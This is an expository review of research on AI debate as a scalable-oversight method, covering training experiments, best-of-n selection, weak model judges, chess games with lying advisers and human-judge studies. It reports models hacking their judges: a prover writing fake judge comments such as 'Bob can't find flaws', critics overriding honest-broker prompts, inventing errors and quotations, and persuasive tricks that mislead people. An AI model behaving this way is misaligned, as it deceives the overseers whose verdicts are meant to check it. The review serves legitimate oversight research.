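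The experiment does show that the rules alone don't teach small models to split claims sensibly, an ability the theory assumes. Guan and Hou propose building up to the full game in stages. They would first use subclaims that a program can check, then filter out incoherent ones, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable before training both players together. They would test obfuscation last.

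### Does it matter that the prover led?

Anil and colleagues had proved that a prover-verifier game can collapse when the prover commits first, because a prover rewarded for acceptance may do best by sending uninformative messages. Guan and Hou's prover also went first, but the theorem doesn't explain their result because it depends on payoffs that prover-estimator debate doesn't use. In Anil and colleagues' game, both players could lose from a change in strategy, whereas in prover-estimator debate one player's loss is the other's gain. An uninformative prover also gains nothing in prover-estimator debate. If its subclaims are as unpredictable as coin flips, an estimator that answers 50% leaves it with an average reward of zero, because the prover can't predict in which direction the estimate is wrong.

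*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has the prover lead, partly because its proof repeatedly plays the prover against itself to construct the estimator, which requires a fixed prover. The paper proves that, with the prover leading, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium, provided that its arguments are stable and it can answer the subclaims. This order of play is therefore compatible with honesty here, although it encourages collapse in the prover and skeptic game.

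Guan and Hou used different rewards again in their training. They rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, not for the prover's losses. They describe the prover's reward only in general terms, saying it encourages the prover to find subclaims that the estimator misjudges and to reach correct final answers. The details matter because if the prover got more reward for a larger error without having to predict its direction, coin-flip subclaims would be ideal, since an estimate of 50% is always off by 50 points. As the leader, the prover would then have a reason to be uninformative, much as in Anil and colleagues' game.

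The negative rewards also suggest that the prover either played the original game badly or was trained with different payoffs. Under the original payoffs, a prover can avoid any loss by calling every estimate "about right", which earns zero in each round and leaves it with whatever it got for its initial answer. An experimenter could test which explanation is correct by running the same models with the original payoffs and checking whether the prover learns to stop losing.

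## Debate as the source of reward for stronger models

Guan and Hou's small models learned little from a complicated game. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on larger models playing a much simpler game. A prover solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution once, and a weaker model gives a verdict, which is the only source of reward for both players. Kenton and colleagues measured whether the trained model's own answers improved, whereas *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* measured how accurate the judge became.

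Kenton and colleagues wanted to improve reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model scores the answers instead of a person or an answer key. They write that a program can fully check very few tasks. For example, a coding agent should write code that is easy to maintain, and no test measures that. People can't score everything either, because one attempt at a long task may run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers expect developers to use each generation of models to score the next, so the judge will often be weaker than the model it scores.

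### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The prover started as a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The prover began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

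Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward: a judge that read only the solution (the baseline), a judge that also read the critic's reply (debate), and the answer key. The answer key gave a rough upper limit on how well training on a judge's verdicts could work. The judge always had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if some of the reasoning was bad.

A single model played both roles and could reason privately at any length before writing the text the judge saw. The critic's visible text was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit.

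### When reward and accuracy come apart

The researchers needed a measure of judge hacking that a judge couldn't improve just by accepting more answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right scores 0. In the made-up example below, the prover gets 700 of 1,000 problems right at both stages, so it has improved only at persuading the judge.

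| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 650 of 700 | 100 of 300 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Late | 690 of 700 | 250 of 300 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

The baseline followed this pattern, except that the prover also got worse at mathematics. The prover's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the prover's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC held steady for much longer, and the prover's accuracy stayed near its peak.

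| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program with the reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The gain is only two points, and the researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak is really higher. They acknowledge that this estimate is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadiness after the peak matters more in practice, because nobody can see when accuracy has peaked without an answer key, so someone training on the judge alone would probably continue for too long.

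Some of this steadiness could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and only half of each batch trained the prover's solutions. A baseline run at the same pace would show how much this matters. Slower training is probably not the whole explanation, because matches between earlier and later versions suggested that both players had roughly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy stayed level after that.

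The transcripts also show that the baseline prover learned to add comments in the voices of the judge and of Bob, the critic its prompt told it to expect. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one baseline problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding to it. Nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, and before lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The prover counted the possible sets of letters 1 to 7 still in the pile, 2⁷ = 128, and assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are done, so the correct answer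 is 704. The prover wrote "Bob can't find flaws" below its solution and predicted an "Easy win." The judge retraced the prover's steps and accepted 128.

In a debate about another problem, the prover had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It turned the problem into a cubic equation that needed three positive roots, checked a condition that doesn't guarantee them, and answered with an expression equal to about 15.86. The critic, which had 100 words, reduced a page of algebra to one claim that the judge could check: the equation has only one real root at the value the prover had chosen, so that value is impossible. The objection was correct (the true minimum is about 15.97), and the judge rejected the answer.

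### A critic that also hacks the judge

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Its default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and the reward had more influence than the prompt. Some of its late critiques identified steps that the prover had skipped. Others were less useful and complained about harmless ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

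In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed during training in these runs. When the judge rejects nearly everything, a right answer earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the prover has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers now think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit prevented this here, but it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

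They accept some dishonesty from the critic because they keep only the prover's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts are. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the prover must write a solution that survives any attack. That advantage is acceptable as long as right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. A judge that accepted 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would be terrible, but its verdicts would still favor right answers.

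In another experiment that supports this point, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. They also told the prover to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. The prover still learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debates with ordinary prompts. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that has been told to mislead may be easier to correct than one that has learned to.

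Without a critic, the prover hacked the weakened judge very quickly. With one critique, the judge's MCC held up better, although the critic bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. When the prover could also reply to the critique, the MCC held up better still, and accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique, even though the prover's replies were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, early experiments found no benefit from a reply.

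Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. The prover hacked the judge faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly when the prover had to write short numbered steps. Early debate runs did no better than the baseline when they allowed draws or used a separate critic model that didn't learn. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must learn alongside the prover.

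### Choosing the best of many answers

Training runs like these are expensive, and when both players change at once, it is hard to tell which one produced the result. In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published a cheaper way to study the same question. In this method, called best-of-n sampling, a model writes many answers to one question, and the procedure keeps the one the judge scores highest out of n random draws. Like training, this method favors answers the judge scores highly, and it favors them more strongly as n grows, but it doesn't change the model.

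A single pool of answers is enough to calculate the effect of any n. If N answers are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the probability of choosing the answer with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With 50 answers, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20.

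To add a critic, the researchers collected 50 critiques of each solution and had the judge score the solution after each one. A stronger critic uses the same formula in reverse to select critiques that leave the solution with a low score. The procedure then selects among the solutions by their average score against that critic. A third stage adds 20 replies to each critique. With this stage, the procedure takes about 52,500 model calls and costs around $500 per question, so the main study used only 28 questions.

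Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and replies, with its private reasoning turned off. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single word, and the probability it assigned to "yes" was the score. The questions were ones Sonnet answered correctly 5% to 60% of the time. They came from competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs in Lean (miniF2F). Most accuracies appear only in charts, so the table mainly shows their direction.

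| Task | Selecting by the judge's score alone | Adding a reply to the critique | Debate compared with letting the prover think longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Accuracy falls as the judge's score rises | Accuracy rises further | Debate does better |
| Grid puzzles | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises further | Debate does better |
| Lean proofs | Some judge hacking | Accuracy falls | Longer thinking does better |

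Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. On the programs and proofs, where selection had exploited the judge's errors (judge hacking), the critic lowered the judge's scores and raised accuracy. But letting the prover reply was harmful on the proofs, because the prover then won more often with answers that were less often correct.

The group then tested whether the critic also has to improve. It compared unselected critiques with the best of ten, and did the same for replies. On average, selection made essentially no difference to accuracy. On programs, selecting critiques seemed to help slightly once replies were allowed, but the margin of error was too wide to tell.

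Results varied between the questions in this average. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics helped because they could find a specific input on which the program failed. On another, even the best-of-ten critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting for persuasiveness made the result worse.

One of these critiques shows how little the judge may have checked. The program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critic tried the simplest network with two branches, where the walker starts between two end points, and wrongly concluded that the program's answer of 6 was right. A strong critic said the right answer was 4, and the program's chance of winning dropped from 59% to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach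 the other. The strong critic correctly said that the program failed on this case but gave the wrong value, and a judge that answers in one word has no room to calculate the right one.

Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have shown that a learning critic is useless. Selecting among ten or twenty answers may be too weak to exploit a fixed critic, and some of the accuracy curves were beginning to bend down. The method also treats each question separately, so it can't detect a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such tricks matter. Their models' reward carried over from training problems to new ones much better when it came from a judge than from an answer key, probably because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics.

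### Judges that check and judges that defer

Elasky and colleagues didn't train or select anything. They measured how well a weak judge's verdicts would serve as rewards, using a critic that was free to agree with the solution. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing right answers and one for recognizing wrong ones. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

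Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one. Opus 4.6 solved about 61% of the grid puzzles, so a judge that accepted all its answers would have an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

The table gives the scores from the June 2026 version of Elasky and colleagues' online report, which added mathematics to the programs and grid puzzles in their May paper. The last column, taken from a reply to a reader, gives the difference in ordinary accuracy in percentage points.

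| Task | Advocates and judge | Solution alone | Solution defended by its author | Debate | Accuracy gain of debate over one-sided defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (not significant) |
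| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (not significant) |

The June report says that debate improved on one-sided defense in five of eight pairings and had no effect on "the other two," but its figures show three without a clear gain. Judges did clearly better with debate than with the solution alone in only four pairings. With gpt-oss on mathematics, adding the author's defense lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only brought it back to 0.746. In the weakest pairing, the judge did better on mathematics without any arguments.

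Mathematics may suit this kind of debate less well because a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The first version of the online report describes models that reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, and concludes that debate fails as a way to supervise final answers in mathematics. The June version is more positive and reports gains over one-sided defense in two of three pairings. Kenton and colleagues mention the same difficulty. A judge that has found a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem to learn whether the answer is right.

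In the three pairings where debate helped in the May paper, most of the improvement came from judges recognizing wrong answers. Compared with one-sided defense, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right answers they rejected. The exception was Opus 4.5, which had rejected too many right answers when it saw only the solution, and changed mostly by accepting more of them. Accepting a wrong answer is the worse error in training because it teaches the model to repeat a mistake, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

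The size of the gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. For the larger Qwen pair on programs, both versions of the online report imply a gain of 14 points in macro-F1 over one-sided defense. With a simpler prompt, the one-sided baseline improved and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which the paper treats as the reliable figure. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, since replacing the critic with a second author that defends its own solution didn't close the gap.

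One reader objected that macro-F1 could favor debate simply because a judge that hears two sides accepts and rejects more evenly. The accuracy figures in the last column largely resolve this concern. The reader also said that a critic free to agree with the prover isn't an adversary, and that the setup is closer to a grader with some assistance. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate is not adversarial, and they plan to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games.

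In the May paper, debate helped only when the critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone and the judge checked the critic's claims. A judge that doesn't check the claims just summarizes them and weighs how credible they sound. In every pairing, the advocate model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage didn't predict success.

The June version makes the second condition look less secure. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The report says the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though its prompt told it to verify. Yet this is one of the pairs in which the paper found checking in nearly every correct verdict on programs.

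The two findings can both be true. The paper measured checking only in correct verdicts, which leaves out most of the cases where the judge followed a mistaken critic. A judge can also do a calculation but let the critic choose which one. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of the critics', as one would expect if the judges mostly adopted the critics' opinions. However, critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, where a judge would do worse anyway. The evidence that a better-informed critic helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the judge's checking does.

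An honest critic's opinion improves the judge's verdicts whether the judge checks it or defers to it. But Kenton and colleagues' critic learned during training to object to nearly everything, and a judge that defers to such a critic would reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Further rounds and fixed critics

The three studies seem to disagree about whether replies help. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from speeches after the critic's first, Arcadia Alignment found that a reply helped on two tasks and hurt on the third, and Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit only with a weakened judge. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the critic behaves. Elasky and colleagues' critic may agree with a right answer, which leaves the prover with little to defend. Arcadia prompted its critic never to concede, and Kenton and colleagues' critic learned not to, so these critics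 also attack right answers, and a reply can keep the judge from rejecting them.

The judge's ability could matter too, because a judge that can solve the problem itself can dismiss a bad objection without help. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results but only partly fits Arcadia's. When Arcadia let its judge reason before ruling on programs, selection by the judge alone worked better, but the extra rounds still helped.

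The disagreement about self-play is sharper. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic had to learn alongside the prover, while Arcadia found no measurable gain from improving the critic. Training gives a prover time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks and to use it on every problem. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the untrained model already writes, and few of those will happen to exploit the critic's weaknesses.

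Arcadia's fixed critic is also stronger than it sounds, because the procedure averages the judge's score over many critiques of each solution, so one misleading critique does little damage. In a follow-up analysis posted under the study, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from this averaging, and very little from picking the harshest ones, except on programs with replies. In Kenton and colleagues' training, the judge voted eight times but read only one critique each time. Their tests of fixed critics were also preliminary, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to. A fairer test would be to train the same prover against a fixed critic and a learning one, averaging several critiques in both cases.

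All three studies used problems whose answers a program can check, and none tested the recursive splitting of claims that the theory recommends for harder questions. For subjects without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a smaller model with a smaller judge, then measuring the results with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. The stronger judge could reveal that the model had learned to exploit the weaker one, unless both judges make the same mistakes.

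## People as judges, from chess advice to debates

When a question has no answer key, a person often has to judge the models' arguments while knowing less than the models. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported a small test of this with chess players. A weak player faced a chess computer and took advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose. The player knew that some advisers were lying but not which ones. The advisers stood for AI systems that people might one day ask how to make AI safe. Some of those systems might be working against the people asking.

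The computer was supposed to be too strong for the player alone but weaker than the advisers. The advisers could explain their suggestions and argue with each other in a group chat, but they could not consult chess programs. They also could not settle a disagreement by playing the game out, because the game was meant to resemble decisions about dangerous technology, where nobody can try a plan and then take it back.

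### Two games with lying advisers

In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated the rating of the computer opponent, Komodo 12, at 1200 to 1300. Alex won in two and a half hours, although by the standard rating formula a player 400 points weaker than the opponent can expect to score about 9%.

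Alex won mostly by judging the moves themselves, not by working out whom to trust. At the end, he gave a 70% chance that an adviser called Aphyer was honest, but Aphyer was one of the liars. He took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided positions that looked risky. He said he recognized many of the suggested moves as good although he wouldn't have thought of them, and that judging moves was much easier than finding them.

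Aphyer's account makes the win less reassuring. He had planned to give honest advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. He thought fifteen more moves would probably have been enough.

In this game, a dishonest adviser also correctly warned against a move that an honest adviser supported. On move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex chose a quieter move, and a chess engine later showed that the danger was real. Nine moves later, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but everyone found the sacrifice suspicious and Alex ignored it. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should hold back correct moves that look like tricks, though he thought this would be a risky way to help someone.

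In the second game, Max, the player, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Max lost. On move 22, a lying adviser called Blake told him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out and Max took the rook. White then captured his queen. Unlike most disputes in these games, this one depended on a single reply, which a beginner could have checked with another minute.

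By the end of the game, Max was sure that Blake was lying. He was right, but he still lost. Alex won the other game despite trusting a liar. *Deception Chess* covers only these two games, which differed in the players, the gap in skill and the strength of the computer. They can't show how often this kind of advice helps, and are more useful as examples of what makes the judging difficult.

### Why a good move is hard to judge

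In the legality game, the prover could settle whether the king was safe along a file by listing what stood on six squares. But a claim that a move is good is about the rest of the game, because it means the player will have a strong answer to whatever the opponent does. A typical position offers around 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 700 million ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. An adviser describes one of these lines, and the judge has to decide whether each side is playing its best moves and whether the final position is good.

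The advocates in Irving and colleagues' debates could settle a dispute about Go by playing the game to the end. Zane's rules prevented this, so each line stopped at a position that someone still had to evaluate.

*AI debate*, a related post, presents short debates between two imaginary AIs, one of them dishonest, and invites readers to choose a move. In one position, the honest AI recommended a modest pawn move to defend another pawn. The dishonest one recommended pushing the same pawn two squares and described a series of checks and captures that would leave White ahead in material. A reader who gave his Chess.com rating as about 1450 questioned both AIs at length and trusted the dishonest one with 75% confidence. According to a chess engine, the honest AI's move left White the equivalent of two pawns ahead, while the dishonest AI's left White two pawns behind.

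The reader could see that the captures won material, but not that Black would have the better position afterwards. Even after looking at the engine's analysis, he said it wasn't clear to him why Black was winning. The honest AI had told him that the same captures favored Black after a different first move, but he used his questions to test other replies and never asked about the captures after this move.

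In another position, three readers, one with a US rating of 2100, all chose the dishonest AI's move. That position is weaker evidence because the two moves were close in strength, as the author admitted. One of the three wrote that once a line went three or more moves deep, he could no longer spot traps and had to go with whichever AI was more persuasive.

A wider gap in skill makes this worse. In Zane's second game, the advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two with a beginner, so they relied on general principles, such as when to trade pieces. The honest adviser found it hard to justify his advice this way, since a liar can usually find a principle that supports a bad move.

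### Five hundred judges with beliefs of their own

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested many more people on questions with known answers. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507, after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and some others to balance the groups. Each person judged one of 100 questions, ten on each of ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and 3D printing of organs.

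For every development, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, then a true and a false statement about a detail. One pair of general beliefs concerned whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The true statement about a detail was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will find the false statement more plausible.

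Participants first gave their general belief, then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each made three speeches of up to 100 words. Then they answered again. In the debate about supersonic flight, the advocate for the true statement pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. Its opponent argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't work. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, but some may have remembered Concorde.

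Participants' prior beliefs determine which errors a debate can reveal in this design. A debate can only mislead people if they all start with the right answer, while any push away from a wrong answer they all share looks like an improvement. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the participants to start with the false general belief so that the same experiment could count both corrections and new mistakes.

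The table compares debate with consultancy. The numbers of people follow from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

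The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did, but moved people toward wrong answers about as often as toward right ones. It also raised people's confidence more, although they became no more accurate. A developer who trained a model on these people's approval would be rewarding persuasion.

Carro and colleagues tested the gain from debate with McNemar's test, which counts only the people who changed their answers. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. Because they ran many tests, which makes a lucky result somewhere more likely, they applied a standard correction. It raised the figure to p = 0.028, which is still significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

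The debate group happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group, so debate looks better when you compare gains than when you compare final scores. The low start doesn't explain the gain, though. If people had just guessed again, about half of the 38 initially right answers would have become wrong, but only four did.

People who began with the false general belief improved the most, from 9 right answers out of 45 to 20, though more than half were still wrong after reading the debate. Those who began with the true belief went from 29 to 33 out of 47. Neither change is significant by itself.

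Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions. This evidence is weak because the score is not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Three votes instead of one

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues also combined people's verdicts by forming 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counting each group's votes. With a simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). Weighting produced the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but it was already ahead before the debate, and the number of correct groups rose by 14 with either method.

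A majority vote magnifies its members' shared tendency to be right or wrong. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. A debate that moves individuals from below 50% to above it will therefore look more effective in a vote than in individual scores. Many of the voters were also the people whose individual gains appear in the table, so the voting result doesn't independently confirm that debate helps.

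In a separate experiment, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, but this did not improve their members' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

People's confidence was more useful. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of the verdicts after a debate were right. Only 27.6% of the verdicts were given with a confidence of at least 85, but 75% of those were right. Someone supervising a model could use the confident verdicts and set the others aside, as Bowman had suggested for unresolved debates. This would be riskier with a single adviser, since the consultant raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

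### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to language models as well. The models in this table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
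| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly benefited, while the much smaller Gemma fell to about the level of guessing. Every other model in the table finished far above the people's 57.6%. The people learned more from the debates, but most of the models would be better judges for these questions.

To imitate people's prior beliefs, the researchers also told models to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered the models' average starting accuracy to around 50%, close to the human level. GPT-4o then gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate.

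These results are hard to interpret because the instructions conflicted. The model was told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that kept giving the false answer may just have been staying in character.

Voting helped the models less than it helped people. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with confidence-weighted votes, went from 52.5% to 55.3%, which is not a significant gain, and panels of seven did no better. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting can't cancel those mistakes out. Discussion did help when seven judges came from several models (58.3% to 64.3%), but those judges also played different characters, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

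### When the better speaker is wrong

In these debates, both sides were the same model following the same instructions. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses a rhetorical trick. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one language model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. The judges were 369 people who had not read the stories. Each read one debate and named the guilty person, earning a small bonus if they were right.

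In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques. It repeated its first impression of the case so that later evidence would seem less important (anchoring), made its speeches longer, used faulty logic such as a false choice between two options, or put its argument in technical language. The opening speeches and the other side's speeches stayed the same. The culprit's accuser used the technique in half of these debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half.

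The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half of the verdicts could expect to win nearly 59% when it used a technique and about 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The techniques help honest and dishonest debaters alike, so their use makes winning a weaker sign of being right.

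Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so a typical attempt at these tricks might work less well. But nobody had trained the debaters on people's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues' models learned to exploit a model judge through training alone, and a debater trained on human verdicts could presumably learn techniques that work better than these four.

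When asked after their verdict, only 30% of readers correctly named the side that had used a trick. These readers had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may help people resist it, but some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier. Four stories are too few to separate these explanations.

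Of the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Physical evidence may be easier to test than claims about a suspect's motives, or careful readers may pay more attention to it. Researchers could find out which by telling some judges to look for physical evidence.

Readers also bring confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues treat it as an obstacle to human oversight in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Because of this bias, training a model on approval can reward it for agreeing with its judge even when the judge is wrong. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects, where people's beliefs should be weaker. They note that people's accuracy improved less in an earlier experiment by Rahman and colleagues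 about COVID-19 and climate change, though those people also started out more accurate.

A persuader without an opponent may be more dangerous than any of these techniques. Carro and colleagues' consultant changed the answers of 34 of 80 people, slightly more than half of them from right to wrong. A person's agreement with a single AI adviser may therefore be weak evidence that the adviser is right.

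### Different tasks or different judges

People gained from debate in Carro and colleagues' study and most models did not, although both read the same debates. This doesn't show that people are better at learning from arguments, because the questions were not equally difficult for the two kinds of judge. The facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little for a debate to add, while the subject was new to many of the people.

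Khan and colleagues' earlier experiment provides a fairer comparison, because neither kind of judge could read the story. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both the people and the model judge. The difference therefore seems to depend more on what the judge already knows than on whether the judge is a person.

The findings on code and mathematics mostly fit this explanation. Debate helped Elasky and colleagues' model judges only when the critic was better than the judges at recognizing wrong answers. People can also benefit in mathematics, as they did when judging solutions from Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover.

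A judge's lack of knowledge is not enough to make debate helpful. Gemma-3-4B had plenty to learn from the debates but did much worse after them, and the smallest judge in Elasky and colleagues' study gained nothing from debate on programs or mathematics. The beginner in Zane's second game knew the least and still followed the wrong advice. A judge also has to be able to follow the arguments and have time to test them, which depends on both the judge and the task. An experimenter could separate the judge's effect from the task's by giving people and models of varying ability the same debates about recent events that none of them could know about, and changing only how much of the evidence they could check.
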